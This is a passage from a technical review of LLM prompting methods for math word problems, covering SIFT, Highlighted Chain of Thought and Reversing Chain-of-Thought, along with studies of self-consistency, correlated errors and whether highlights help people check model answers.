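### Cost and self-consistency

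Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting calls the model once per problem. SIFT needs three calls if the first two answers agree, six if they agree after Forward Optimization, ten if they agree after Inverse Generation, and eleven if they never agree. Easy problems therefore take fewer calls than hard ones.

A user could instead spend the same amount on sampling several ordinary answers and taking a vote. Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches with Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and found that SIFT reached similar accuracy with about two-thirds as many output tokens. Output tokens cost more than input tokens because a model has to generate them one at a time.

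SIFT's advantage is less clear when the count includes input tokens. According to Zeng and colleagues, the formatting rules and examples in the prompts for writing a Sticker add a lot to the total and make it vary widely. They report that SIFT was still generally more accurate for a given total, and they expect shorter prompts to reduce token use.

SIFT and self-consistency can also be combined. With ten samples, Zeng and colleagues tried three ways of doing so:

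- Sampling several Stickers and voting on the answers they led to gave 80.29%, about one point more than a single run of SIFT with greedy decoding (79.23%).
- Sampling several answers from the Sticker and several from the query and Sticker, and voting within each group, gave 86.28%.
- Running the whole of SIFT ten times and voting on the results gave 88.25%.

Varying the reasoning therefore helped much more than varying the Stickers. On this test, the model seems to solve problems less consistently than it summarises them.

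Voting over several runs of SIFT consistently beat voting over the same number of ordinary answers, in one case by 3.49 points. This comparison favours SIFT because each run calls the model at least three times, so ten runs take 30 to 110 calls, while ordinary self-consistency with ten answers takes ten. If the 3.49-point margin is for ten samples, voting over ordinary answers reached about 84.8%, well above the 79.23% from one run of SIFT.

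All of these comparisons use one small model and one set of school word problems. They don't show how SIFT compares with self-consistency for a large reasoning model, or on problems where misreading is the main difficulty.

### How two answers can agree and both be wrong

SIFT accepts a wrong answer whenever both attempts arrive at it. The probability of this is

$$P(\text{false agreement}) = P(\text{both wrong}) \times P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

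If each answer were wrong 25% of the time, the errors were independent, and two wrong answers matched one time in ten, both attempts would give the same wrong answer on about 0.6% of problems (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.1). If the second attempt always repeated the first one's error, this would happen on 25% of problems. SIFT's answers are not independent, because the same model writes both and both prompts contain the same Sticker.

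An experiment by Zeng and colleagues suggests that false agreement is a real problem. When they skipped the first round of Forward Optimization, so that the model went straight from Stage 1 to Inverse Generation, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.56% after Stage 1 to 74.07%, below the 74.37% it achieved without SIFT. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 92.57% to 90.90%, also below the 91.43% it achieved without SIFT.

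Stage 1 had already settled the problems on which the first two answers agreed. If the experiment kept those answers, as the algorithm does, the drop must come from the remaining problems, where the alternative was the direct answer. For Llama, a net 46 problems went from a correct direct answer to a wrong answer on which both attempts agreed, probably because Inverse Generation started from a solution based on a faulty Sticker. A Sticker rebuilt from a misreading tends to repeat it, and one later round of correction was evidently not enough. Zeng and colleagues similarly conclude that a Sticker has to be correct before it is worth adapting to the model's preferred wording.

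When a model can also read the query, how much a faulty list of facts misleads it seems to depend on the model's size. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen3 models to restate a problem, list its facts and write a plan before solving it. For problems the models had solved, they then multiplied every number in those opening sections by a random factor between two and five, and had the models continue from the corrupted text with the original problem still available.

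On GSM8K, the 1.7-billion-parameter model now got 37.3% of these problems wrong, compared with 22.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 9.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger models often started with the corrupted numbers, then reread the problem and detected the mismatch. Sticker errors are usually much subtler than this corruption, so they are less disruptive but also harder to detect. Even with the query in the second prompt, the second answer may be wrong, especially when the model is small.

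Even a perfect Sticker can't prevent every false agreement. The model could reverse the comparison between the boots and the heels in both attempts, or override the rabbits' infertility twice. It may also read everything correctly but make the same reasoning mistake both times. SIFT can't detect any of these errors by comparing the answers, because the answers match.

### Agreement as a test of understanding

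*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also found that agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. The paper analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it by asking each question 50 times. On GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers were the same in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

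Agreement was a better sign that an answer was correct when the models reasoned step by step. For GPT-4.1 mini, the error rate among high-agreement answers was 39% without a chain-of-thought prompt and 28% with one. Agreement also tended to be a better sign on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, than on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question. Two wrong answers are much less likely to match by accident on AIME, so SIFT's acceptance rule should be more reliable there than on multiple-choice tests.

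Using a second model would not make the answers independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that two models had both answered incorrectly. If the models picked randomly among the three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time, and errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models.

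These studies mostly concern repeated answers to the same text, whereas SIFT changes the text, which should help in some cases. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) separates a model's stable preference for one wrong answer to a question from any further dependence between its samples. Rewording the question might expose such a preference, while repeating it verbatim won't.

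*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) shows how much the wording of a request can affect a model's answer. Researchers stopped reasoning models partway through a problem and asked for the answer in two different ways. The two answers matched less than half the time early in the reasoning and 87% of the time near the end. In a separate check of 134 cases where repeated requests had agreed on a wrong answer, a small reasoning model had settled on that answer in only 24.6%. Unfinished reasoning is less of a concern for SIFT because it compares finished solutions, but agreement between answers to different texts is still a better test than agreement between repeated answers to the same text.

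The weakness of SIFT's version is that it uses only one alternative text at a time. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on benchmark problems reworded in many ways meant to preserve their answers. On 500 GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-7B answered 87.6% correctly in the original wording, but only 27.6% in every wording. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 82.6% and 18.8%. These results show that a correct answer to one version doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the next. The lower figures don't mean that the models understood only a fifth or a quarter of the problems, because it is hard to answer many versions without a single mistake.

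Thakur and colleagues also checked how many rewordings it takes to find this instability. One random rewording revealed only 30% of the problems where at least one version changed whether a model answered correctly. Five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%. A Sticker may expose dropped conditions better than a random rewording does, because it leaves out exactly what the model failed to notice, but a single agreement between two versions is still a fairly weak test.

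Disagreement between the two answers can also be misleading. A model may understand a problem but fail on the Sticker because it handles numbered lists worse than ordinary sentences. This supports Zeng and colleagues' reason for including Inverse Generation, but it also means SIFT will sometimes revise a correct Sticker.

Some of the instability that Thakur and colleagues measured may come from faulty rewordings. In one of their examples, the model Phi-4 correctly calculated the total thickness of four books as 188 mm. When the problem was reworded as a series of smaller questions, Phi-4 answered that there was too little information. The reworded text, as the paper presents it, includes none of the measurements, so Phi-4 may have been right. A language model checked that each rewording kept the same answer, and no human validated its judgements. Forward Optimization has the same limitation,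 because it relies on a model to detect differences between two texts.

### Trained versions and newer models

No other group appears to have published a replication of SIFT. Zeng and colleagues suggest training small models to perform SIFT internally, which would avoid the extra calls, but the closest work so far differs from SIFT in important ways.

Sun and colleagues' ReFIne models come closest to writing a Sticker. Sun and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning on about 8,000 worked solutions in the new format. Qwen3-8B had written these one section at a time, and only those with correct final answers were kept. They then trained the models with GRPO on 2,000 mostly harder problems, rewarding four things equally: a correct answer, the right sections in the right order, references to the earlier sections, and a confidence score that matched whether the answer was correct.

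None of these rewards checks whether the listed facts match the query. The reward for references only checks for the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" in the reasoning. A model could earn it by mentioning its list of facts without using it, although this doesn't seem to have happened much. For every model and test, Claude Opus judged that at least 91.8% of the references drew on relevant content from the section they mentioned. The models write only one solution, so there is no second answer to compare it with.

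To measure the effect of the format, Sun and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on plain reasoning. Listing the facts did not generally improve accuracy. For a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy was slightly lower with the format on all four tests, for example 87.9% against 89.5% without it on GSM8K and 41.1% against 45.6% on AIME 2024. With the format, the Qwen3 models did about as well on GSM8K and MATH-500, worse on AIME 2024 and slightly better on GPQA-Diamond. According to most of the judgements Sun and colleagues collected from models and people, the format made the reasoning easier to follow. Their results suggest that, if SIFT improves accuracy, comparing answers may matter more than listing the facts.

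Agreement between the answers to two versions of a question can also serve as a training signal. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question and a rephrased version of it several times. They used the most common answer to each version as the target for the other, so the training needed no reference answers. Rewarding agreement on a single version can teach a model to give the same wrong answer every time, a known problem they wanted to avoid.

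Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH problems and tested it on GSM8K. Accuracy reached 93.70% with the rephrased questions, compared with 89.76% when the target was the majority answer to the original question. It was 1.4 points higher on a 500-problem sample of MATH, but 0.7 points lower on AIME 2024. Adding a rephrased question makes it harder for a model to earn rewards for an arbitrary answer, but the model can still make the same error on both versions. As *DE-Venus* (2026) notes, the target still depends on the quality and variety of the model's own answers. Unlike a Sticker, the rephrased question is supposed to contain everything in the original, so this training doesn't test whether the model can identify the important facts.

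Newer models also leave much less room for improvement on most of SIFT's benchmarks. Sun and colleagues tested the original Qwen3-8B, a 2025 reasoning model only slightly larger than Qwen2.5-7B. Without SIFT, it scored 95.31% on GSM8K, 96.28% on MATH-500 and 60.00% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 92.87%, 71.80% and 35.86% for Qwen2.5-7B with the full SIFT procedure. On MATH-500, the newer model gets fewer than 20 of the 500 problems wrong, and some of those errors will not come from misreading. Altered problems like those in ReasoningTrap would be a more demanding test, but Zeng and colleagues did not try SIFT on any.

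## Highlighted Chain of Thought: tagging facts in the question and the answer

In Highlighted Chain of Thought (HoT), the model marks the important facts in the question and marks them again where its answer uses them, so that a person can trace each fact from the question to the answer. HoT does not test the model's reading of the question, as SIFT does by comparing two of the model's answers. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) expected the marking to make models more accurate and their answers easier to check. A revised version with more tests appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

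### How the tagging works

The model first writes out the question again with numbered tags around the key phrases. It then answers step by step, putting the same tag around any phrase that refers to a tagged fact. In one example, a family earns $0.50 for every 12 cans it recycles and $1.50 for every 5 kilograms of newspaper, and it has collected 144 cans and 20 kilograms. The tagged question begins:

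`For <fact1>every 12 cans</fact1> you recycle, you receive <fact2>$0.50</fact2>`

When the answer divides 144 by 12, the 12 has the first tag again, and when it multiplies by $0.50, that amount has the second. The $6 earned from the cans has no tag because it is a result and does not appear in the question. A short program then uses the tags to highlight each fact in its own colour.

The model does all this in a single call. The prompt contains eight worked examples in this format, the new question, and an instruction to tag the phrases most relevant to the question's last sentence. Each dataset needs its own eight examples, because the important phrases in a logic puzzle differ from those in a word problem. Nguyen and colleagues produced the examples by tagging 15 questions and answers by hand, then having GPT-4o solve eight questions from each dataset and tag its solutions in the same style.

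In the hand-tagged examples, a phrase counts as a fact if removing it would make the question unanswerable. The number of glasses Kylar buys qualifies, since nobody could calculate the bill without it. Taken literally, though, the rule leaves out the conditions that a model can miss and still reach a wrong answer. Without the sentence about the discount on every second glass, Kylar's bill is $80 instead of $64. Similarly, removing "permanently infertile" from the rabbit puzzle leaves the ordinary Fibonacci problem.

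The instructions for GPT-4o include a better rule, which is to tag a phrase if replacing it with the closest alternative would change the answer. This rule covers both the discount and the infertility. But the model that answers new questions receives neither rule and must infer from the eight examples which phrases to tag.

The original question stays in the prompt above the tagged copy, so the model can still read any condition the copy omits. But HoT doesn't include a step for comparing the copy with the original.

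### A worked example

One problem from ReasoningTrap, the benchmark of familiar problems with altered conditions, asks for the maximum value of $ab^2c^3d^4$, where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are positive numbers that add up to 10. The added condition is that $a = 10$ and $b = c = d = 0$. Since this fixes all four values, the expected answer takes one line:

$$10 \cdot 0^2 \cdot 0^3 \cdot 0^4 = 0$$

Without the added condition, this is a standard exercise. The 10 can be split into ten parts: $a$ once, $b/2$ twice, $c/3$ three times and $d/4$ four times. Their average is 1. The geometric mean of positive numbers can't exceed their average, so

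$$a\left(\frac{b}{2}\right)^2\left(\frac{c}{3}\right)^3\left(\frac{d}{4}\right)^4 \le 1, \qquad ab^2c^3d^4 \le 2^2 \cdot 3^3 \cdot 4^4 = 27{,}648$$

The maximum occurs at $a = 1$, $b = 2$, $c = 3$ and $d = 4$.

With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model restated the problem without the added condition, solved the standard exercise and answered 27,648. It may have been partly recalling a solution from training. Its equations imply $c = 3a$ and $d = 4a$, but it wrote $c = 3$ and $d = 4$, which is right only because $a = 1$.

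With HoT, the model copied the whole question and answered 0, which counts as correct, but its reasoning was poor. It tried the inequality twice without success, tested values that were meant to add up to 10 but came to only 5.208, and then returned to the stated values. It then concluded that the expression approaches its maximum as $b$, $c$ and $d$ approach zero, which is false for positive numbers that add up to 10. Copying the condition probably helped the model return to it, but the model never concluded that the condition settled the problem.

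The problem is also flawed, because $b$, $c$ and $d$ can't be both positive and zero. Jang and colleagues filtered their altered problems for consistency, but this one evidently got through. The best response would have pointed out the contradiction.

### Results on 22 tasks

Nguyen and colleagues compared HoT with chain-of-thought prompting on 22 tasks, including arithmetic, reading comprehension and logic. Both prompts used the same worked examples, with tags only in the HoT version. They tested five models from 2024, which were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, and the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. On the 17 tasks in the paper's first version, HoT raised accuracy by an average of 1.60 points in arithmetic, 2.58 in question answering and reading comprehension, and 2.53 in logical reasoning.

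The effect on accuracy varied widely by dataset and model. On GSM8K, where the models already scored around 95%, accuracy rose by only 0.05 points on average. On AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, it rose from 81.42% to 96.06% for Gemini 1.5 Flash but fell from 90.94% to 87.01% for Llama-3.1-70B.

Results on a single task are not very reliable. AQuA has only 254 questions, and the models' answers varied from run to run. In a later experiment on a sample of AQuA questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 72.50% with ordinary prompting, almost nine points below its score in the main test. The overall gain is more credible because most combinations of model and task improved.

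Nguyen and colleagues report a much larger average gain of 11.38 points on the ReasoningTrap problems. However, one of the chain-of-thought averages, 40.50%, doesn't match its individual scores, which average 50.04%. Correcting it reduces the gain to about 9.0 points, which is still substantial. Writing out the conditions should help most on these problems. In one problem, 12 coins are all identical, but one "is rumored to be heavier". With ordinary prompting, a model started planning how to find the heavy coin with a balance scale. With HoT, it answered that no coin was heavier.

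HoT also reduced the SelfCheckGPT hallucination score from 21.22 to 14.92. SelfCheckGPT samples several answers to the same question and has another model judge whether they support each sentence of the first answer, so the score measures how consistent the answers are, not whether they match the question.

Some of the benefit may also come from rewording. A census passage lists a city's population as 59.38% white, made up of 52.31% non-Hispanic and 7.07% white-Hispanic, and the question is what percentage were not white-Hispanic. Gemini 1.5 Pro subtracted the wrong figure and answered 47.69% with ordinary prompting, but correctly answered 92.93% with HoT. However, the passage printed with the HoT answer also has the clearer wording "52.31% Non-Hispanic White", where the original has "52.31% Non-Hispanic" and places "White" later.

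The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could produce the tags, but their accuracy didn't improve, and The Decoder's *"Highlighted Chain of Thought" prompting boosts LLM accuracy and verifiability* reported that R1 did slightly worse. Nguyen and colleagues point out that R1's developers had warned against including worked examples in its prompts, and HoT requires them. Another possible reason is that reasoning models often restate the question anyway.

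Smaller models had trouble with the format. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 0.22 points on average across 13 tasks, and the drop would have been 1.4 points without a large gain on AQuA. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, 16% of the model's responses repeated the worked examples from the prompt.

### Errors in the copied question

Like other rewrites, the tagged copy can alter the question. In one passage, 1,003 Korean immigrants left for Mexico in 1905, including 802 men and 231 women and children. Asked how many more men there were than women and children, Llama-3.1-70B copied 231 as 201 and answered 601 instead of 571.

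Nguyen and colleagues present this as a copying failure, but the model may have been correcting an apparent mistake in the passage, much as the reasoning models in Jang and colleagues' study dismissed stated conditions as typos. The passage gives a total of 1,003, but 802 and 231 make 1,033. Changing the number of women and children from 231 to 201 fixes the sum. A reader who compared only the tagged copy with the answer would find 201 in both and have no reason to suspect an error.

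When a question is long, the model can leave far more than one number out of its tagged copy. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, the questions averaged 3,244 tokens and the tagged copies only 608, although adding tags should make a copy longer. The model had evidently left out most of the text. For passages of about 345 tokens, the copies were slightly longer than the originals, as expected.

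Copying the question also makes the output much longer when the question is long and the answer is short. On the census passages, an ordinary answer took 62 tokens on average, compared with 469 for HoT.

### Comparison with checking the answer afterwards

HoT is meant to prevent misreading before the model answers, while other prompting methods have the model look for mistakes afterwards. In Chain-of-Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes three to five questions to check it, answers them separately and revises the draft if it finds an inconsistency. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own answer and rewrites it, up to three times.

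Nguyen and colleagues tried both methods on questions about dates, puzzles about the order of seven objects, and R-GSM, a set of school word problems with their sentences rearranged. Both did worse than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, despite using several times as many calls. In the main test, HoT improved average accuracy on all three tasks.

One likely reason is that these methods start from the draft, which may already contain the misreading. If a draft applies Kylar's discount only to the 16th glass, a question such as "What is 60% of $5?" will not expose the error. The model would have to generate a question about which glasses are cheaper and then read the problem's sentence correctly this time.

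The comparison was not entirely fair, however, because the worked examples for the other methods contain mistakes:

- The example of a first draft for Chain-of-Verification correctly works out a date as 6 January and then gives the answer as 5 January. This was probably meant to leave something for the later steps to correct, but it also shows the model how to write a wrong draft.
- In an example for Self-Refine, the critique labels a correct calculation an error and then takes this back.
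- The comparison also included least-to-most prompting, which splits a problem into simpler questions. In one of its examples, the puzzle specifies that a station wagon is older than a hatchback, but the worked solution puts them in the opposite order. It then switches to the right final answer without correcting the order.

The other methods might have done better with better examples. The results are reasonable evidence that asking a model to check itself doesn't automatically help, but they don't show that HoT is better than a well-designed checking procedure.

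### Repetition or tags?

HoT makes the model repeat the question, which can improve accuracy even without tags, as Mekala and colleagues found with EchoPrompt. To separate the effect of repetition from that of tagging, Nguyen and colleagues tested versions of the prompt on four models and six datasets. The table gives average accuracy in percent, recalculated from the individual scores. The last column leaves out AQuA, which had the most erratic results.

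| Prompt | All six datasets | Without AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 81.5 | 81.2 |
| Repeat the question | 83.2 | 83.1 |
| Repeat it with tags in the question | 83.2 | 83.5 |
| Repeat it, with tags in the answer | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| Tags in both (HoT) | 85.6 | 84.7 |

Nguyen and colleagues give HoT's average over the six datasets as 85.05%, but their individual scores average 85.56%.

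Across the six datasets, repetition alone accounts for 1.7 points of HoT's 4.1-point gain. Without AQuA, it accounts for 1.9 of 3.5 points, or more than half. Tagging only the question or only the answer adds almost nothing to repetition, while tagging both adds 1.6 to 2.4 points. This suggests that the link between the question and the answer matters more than the tags themselves.

The individual scores make this conclusion less certain. On AQuA, repeating the question raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 72.5% to 97.0%, while full HoT reached 96.0%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, repetition lowered accuracy from 83.0% to 70.0%, while HoT raised it to 89.5%. Because repetition had large, opposite effects on two closely related models, it may be affecting something other than how well they read, such as how they choose among the options.

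The version with tags only in the answer also did not fully isolate the effect of tagging the answer, because Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-405B still added an average of two or three tags per question, even though the questions in the worked examples had no tags.

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues moved the tags in the example answers to random phrases, so they no longer matched the tags in the questions. Accuracy fell by 2.13 points on average but remained 1.21 points above ordinary prompting. Most of the loss came from AQuA, where accuracy dropped by 9.93 points. On the other datasets, the average loss was less than one point.

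This is weak evidence that matching tags hardly matter, because the tags were scrambled only in the examples. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the models could still tag new questions correctly. A stronger test would make the model continue from an answer whose own tags are in the wrong places.

In the final layer of the two Llama models, the words of the facts received 2.80% of the attention with ordinary prompting and 2.32% with HoT, so the tags don't seem to work simply by drawing attention to the facts. The tags themselves received 4.53%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a tag may come to carry information about the words it encloses, so that attending to the tag serves the same purpose as attending to the words, but they did not test this directly.

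### Training small models to use tags

Prompting often fails with very small models because they can't keep to the format. When Llama-3.2-1B was given no worked examples, 90% of its responses to the ReasoningTrap puzzles were endless repetitions with ever higher tag numbers. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also used supervised fine-tuning to train small models on 3,187 examples of HoT. For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary chain-of-thought solutions.

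Training on HoT raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average from 21.30% to 32.94%, a gain of 11.6 points. Training on ordinary solutions lowered it to 16.70%, so the 16-point difference between the two trained versions overstates the benefit of HoT.

One puzzle begins with a pair of "permanently infertile lions" and asks how many pairs there will be after 13 months. The version trained on ordinary solutions started from "2 fertile pairs" and reached 8,192. The version trained on HoT reasoned that the lions could not reproduce and correctly answered one pair.

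Training on HoT also concentrated the model's attention on fewer tokens. Nguyen and colleagues measured this with attention entropy,

$$H(A) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attention that goes to token $i$. Entropy is zero if all attention goes to a single token and highest if every token gets an equal share. On the puzzles, it was 2.150 for the untrained Qwen model, 2.141 after training on ordinary solutions and 1.773 after training on HoT. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean a sharper focus on the facts, because the tags themselves attract a lot of attention.

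Sun and colleagues reached a less favourable result with ReFIne, where training models to list the facts before solving a problem did not generally improve accuracy. Differences between the studies could explain this. The ReFIne models were mostly larger and already good at reasoning, and Sun and colleagues tested them on standard benchmarks without misleading conditions. ReFIne also puts the facts in a separate list instead of marking them wherever the answer uses them. No experiment has yet compared the two formats on the same model and problems.

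### Do highlights help people check answers?

To find out whether highlights help readers, Nguyen and colleagues had 63 people judge whether models' answers were right. They selected 120 HoT responses, half correct and half incorrect, to school word problems and reading comprehension questions. Participants saw these responses either with or without the highlights. Each person judged ten, with up to two minutes for each and no calculator or notes.

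| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62.38 s | 47.26 s |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 78.82% ± 28.26 | 84.48% ± 20.28 |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 72.21% ± 21.99 | 54.83% ± 30.13 |

People worked about a quarter faster with highlights, but they also accepted more answers, both correct and wrong. They accepted 45% of the wrong answers, up from 28% without highlights. Their overall accuracy on this balanced set fell from about 75.5% to 69.7%.

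The highlights made people more trusting overall, and also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between how often participants accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones fell from 51 percentage points without highlights to 39 with them.

In two answers whose mistakes participants missed, the highlights correctly showed where the numbers came from, but the model used those numbers incorrectly. In one problem, Arash needs 420 for a music festival and has 90, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The answer highlighted the right facts and calculated the club's share as 84, but did not subtract it, so it gave the missing amount as 330 instead of 246. The other answer multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097.

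Highlights can also direct attention away from a missing fact. In one example, a football report mentions three fourth-quarter field goals by the same kicker, of 46, 19 and 37 yards. The model didn't highlight the last one and counted two goals instead of three. A reader who checks only the highlighted text will miss such errors.

The results are uncertain because participants varied widely. If the ± figures are standard deviations between participants and the groups were about equal in size, the standard error of each difference is between six and seven points. The 5.7-point gain on right answers is then smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The 17.4-point loss on wrong answers is about 2.6 times its standard error, so the harm is better established than the benefit.

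The scoring may have exaggerated both differences. When participants ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the answer as judged incorrect. People without highlights took longer on average, so they probably ran out of time more often. Each timeout counted as a mistake if the answer was correct and as a successful judgment if it was incorrect.

Language models did not clearly benefit from the tags either. In a test with six models as judges, GPT-4o identified 43.2% of wrong answers without tags and 36.0% with them, while Llama 3.2 90B improved from 47.2% to 59.6%.

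### The break-even point

Models are usually right more than half the time, so the balanced set doesn't show how highlights would affect checking in practice. Nguyen and colleagues estimate a checker's overall accuracy as

$$P = M H_c + (1 - M) H_i$$

where $M$ is the model's accuracy, and $H_c$ and $H_i$ are people's accuracy on its correct and incorrect answers. For the same model accuracy, highlights improve the result if

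$$0.8448M + 0.5483(1 - M) > 0.7882M + 0.7221(1 - M)$$

This simplifies to

$$0.0566M > 0.1738(1 - M), \qquad M > \frac{0.1738}{0.2304} \approx 0.754$$

By this measure, highlights help overall only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If HoT also made the model two points more accurate, the threshold would fall to about 73%. The models' accuracy is above the threshold on most of the benchmarks, and Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would raise checking accuracy by 3.33 points on average. The models were less accurate on SpartQA, a set of questions about the positions of shapes, and there they estimate a loss of 2.17 points.

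The 75% figure is rough because it depends mainly on the 5.7-point gain on right answers, the less certain of the two differences. If the true gain were zero, highlights would never help, no matter how accurate the model was.

Overall accuracy is also a questionable measure of the value of checking, because it counts rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one as equally bad. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right. At the rates in the study, people without highlights would reject about 201 right answers and accept 14 wrong ones. With highlights, they would reject 147 right answers and accept 23 wrong ones. Their overall accuracy would rise from 78.5% to 83.0%, but someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 95%.

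In this case, highlights lead people to accept 54 more right answers but also nine more wrong ones. That is worthwhile if rejecting a right answer only means that someone has to work it out again. But if missing an error does more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, as it easily could in medicine or law, the highlights do more harm than good, and faster checking can't make up for it.

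### Trust in citations

A larger experiment on citations in AI-generated answers found similar effects. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested Google's AI-generated answers to questions about topics such as gun control and vaccines on 4,927 people chosen to be representative of US adults. Adding references increased trust in the answers, and broken or invented references did so just as much as genuine ones. The effect was stronger among people with less education.

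*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also found that citations increased trust even when they were random, and that trust was lower when people checked them. Both results suggest that readers often treat a reference as a sign of quality and don't use it to check the claim. HoT's highlights are easier to check than most references because the source is the question directly above the answer. Participants in the highlighting study still missed nearly half of the wrong answers.

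Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources made them rely less on wrong ones. A source can contain information that contradicts the answer, but HoT's highlights only point back to text the reader already has and can't reveal an arithmetic mistake. This makes them more like explanations than sources, which may be why they had the less desirable effect.

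Readers may also assume that a highlighted fact played a part in the model's reasoning. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) raises the same concern about retrieval systems, where a model may add citations to documents it didn't use to reach its answer. A matching tag shows that a phrase appears in both the question and the answer, but not that the model used it in its reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest shading each highlight by how reliable it seems, to reduce misplaced trust. They had Gemini 3 Flash rate the tags in 240 responses on whether each tag marked something important and matched between the question and the answer. It gave a low rating to 13.8% of the tags in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones. But it still gave the highest rating to 73.0% of the tags in wrong answers, as one might expect, since many errors lie outside the tags.

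Shading could also make readers trust answers less. Li and Aral tested coloured highlights that showed how confident a model was in each part of its answer, and the highlights made people less willing to trust the answer whether the confidence was high or low. If shaded tags had the same effect, readers would accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones, and the main benefit that highlights seemed to offer would be lost.

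## Reconstructing the question from the answer

A reader can usually work out from a solution what problem it solves. If a model has misread the question, a problem rebuilt from its solution should therefore differ from the original. Several methods from 2022 and 2023 use this idea to check finished answers. The most thorough is Reversing Chain-of-Thought (RCoT) (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023). SIFT's Inverse Generation also works back from a solution, but it does so to reword the facts, whereas RCoT looks for errors.

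### Rebuilding the problem with RCoT

In one problem, Lana has 72 nickels and puts them into stacks of 8. The model's solution assumed 5 nickels in each stack, calculated 72 ÷ 5 = 14.4 and rounded down to 14 stacks. The right answer is 9. RCoT takes four further steps:

1. **Reconstruction.** The model receives its solution without the original problem and writes a problem that the solution would answer. In the new version, Lana has 72 nickels and wants to stack them in piles of 5.
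2. **Decomposition.** The model lists the conditions of both problems. The original has 72 nickels and stacks of 8, and the new version has 72 nickels and piles of 5.
3. **Comparison.** For each condition, the model decides whether it follows from the other problem's list. The stacks of 8 don't follow from the new list, so RCoT records that condition as overlooked. The piles of 5 don't follow from the original list, so RCoT records that condition as invented. The model also checks whether both problems ask for the same thing.
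4. **Revision.** The model receives a list of these mistakes, with reasons, and solves the problem again. This time it divides 72 by 8 and answers 9.

If the comparison finds no differences, RCoT keeps the first answer.

Hiding the original problem in the first step prevents the model from copying the correct condition into the new version. But the solution can still reveal that condition. If the solution first mentions the stacks of 8 but then divides by 5, the rebuilt problem may well include the 8, and RCoT would miss the error.

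Comparing conditions one at a time was essential. When Xue and colleagues had ChatGPT compare the original and rebuilt problems as a whole, its accuracy on GSM8K was 74.2%, below the 79.0% it achieved without RCoT. In one example, Rebecca has eggs, bananas and marbles, and wants to split only the eggs into groups of three. In the rebuilt problem, she groups all the items. ChatGPT judged the two problems equivalent when it compared them as a whole, but noticed the difference when it checked the conditions separately.

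### How well RCoT finds misreadings

The full procedure raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 79.0% to 82.0% on GSM8K and from 51.3% to 55.5% on AQuA, the multiple-choice algebra test. Telling it only to double-check its answer gave 79.3% on GSM8K and sharply lowered accuracy on AQuA, to 42.7%.

RCoT did less well when compared with majority voting. Taking a majority vote over thirty ordinary answers gave an average accuracy of 83.5% across seven tests. Voting over three RCoT runs used about as many tokens and averaged 84.5%, while a single RCoT run averaged 79.4%.

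Xue and colleagues also classified 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers by hand and attributed 45 to misreading. RCoT found the cause in 26 of those 45 cases. It detected five of six overlooked conditions and five of eight misinterpreted questions, but only 16 of 31 invented conditions. It found none of the other 55 errors, such as calculation mistakes, which a comparison of conditions isn't designed to catch. The sample contained only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often RCoT flags a correct solution as wrong.

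RCoT can give bad feedback even after it finds a difference. One problem describes a series of 11 books and 17 movies, and asks how many more movies than books a person has finished after reading 7 books and watching 21 movies. The expected answer is 14. The model's response said that watching 21 of 17 movies was impossible, changed the 21 to 17 and gave 10 as the answer. RCoT detected an invented condition, but its feedback included an instruction to consider all the real conditions, including the irrelevant total of 17. The model answered 10 again. It answered 14 after a person explained that the size of the series didn't matter.

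With handwritten feedback of this kind, ChatGPT reached 94.6% on GSM8K. A person had identified the errors, so this figure reflects the value of good feedback rather than what the model can achieve alone. When the feedback stated only that an answer was wrong and needed checking, accuracy still reached 86.3%. Almost half of the improvement from 79.0% to 94.6% required no explanation of the mistake.

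### Masking a number

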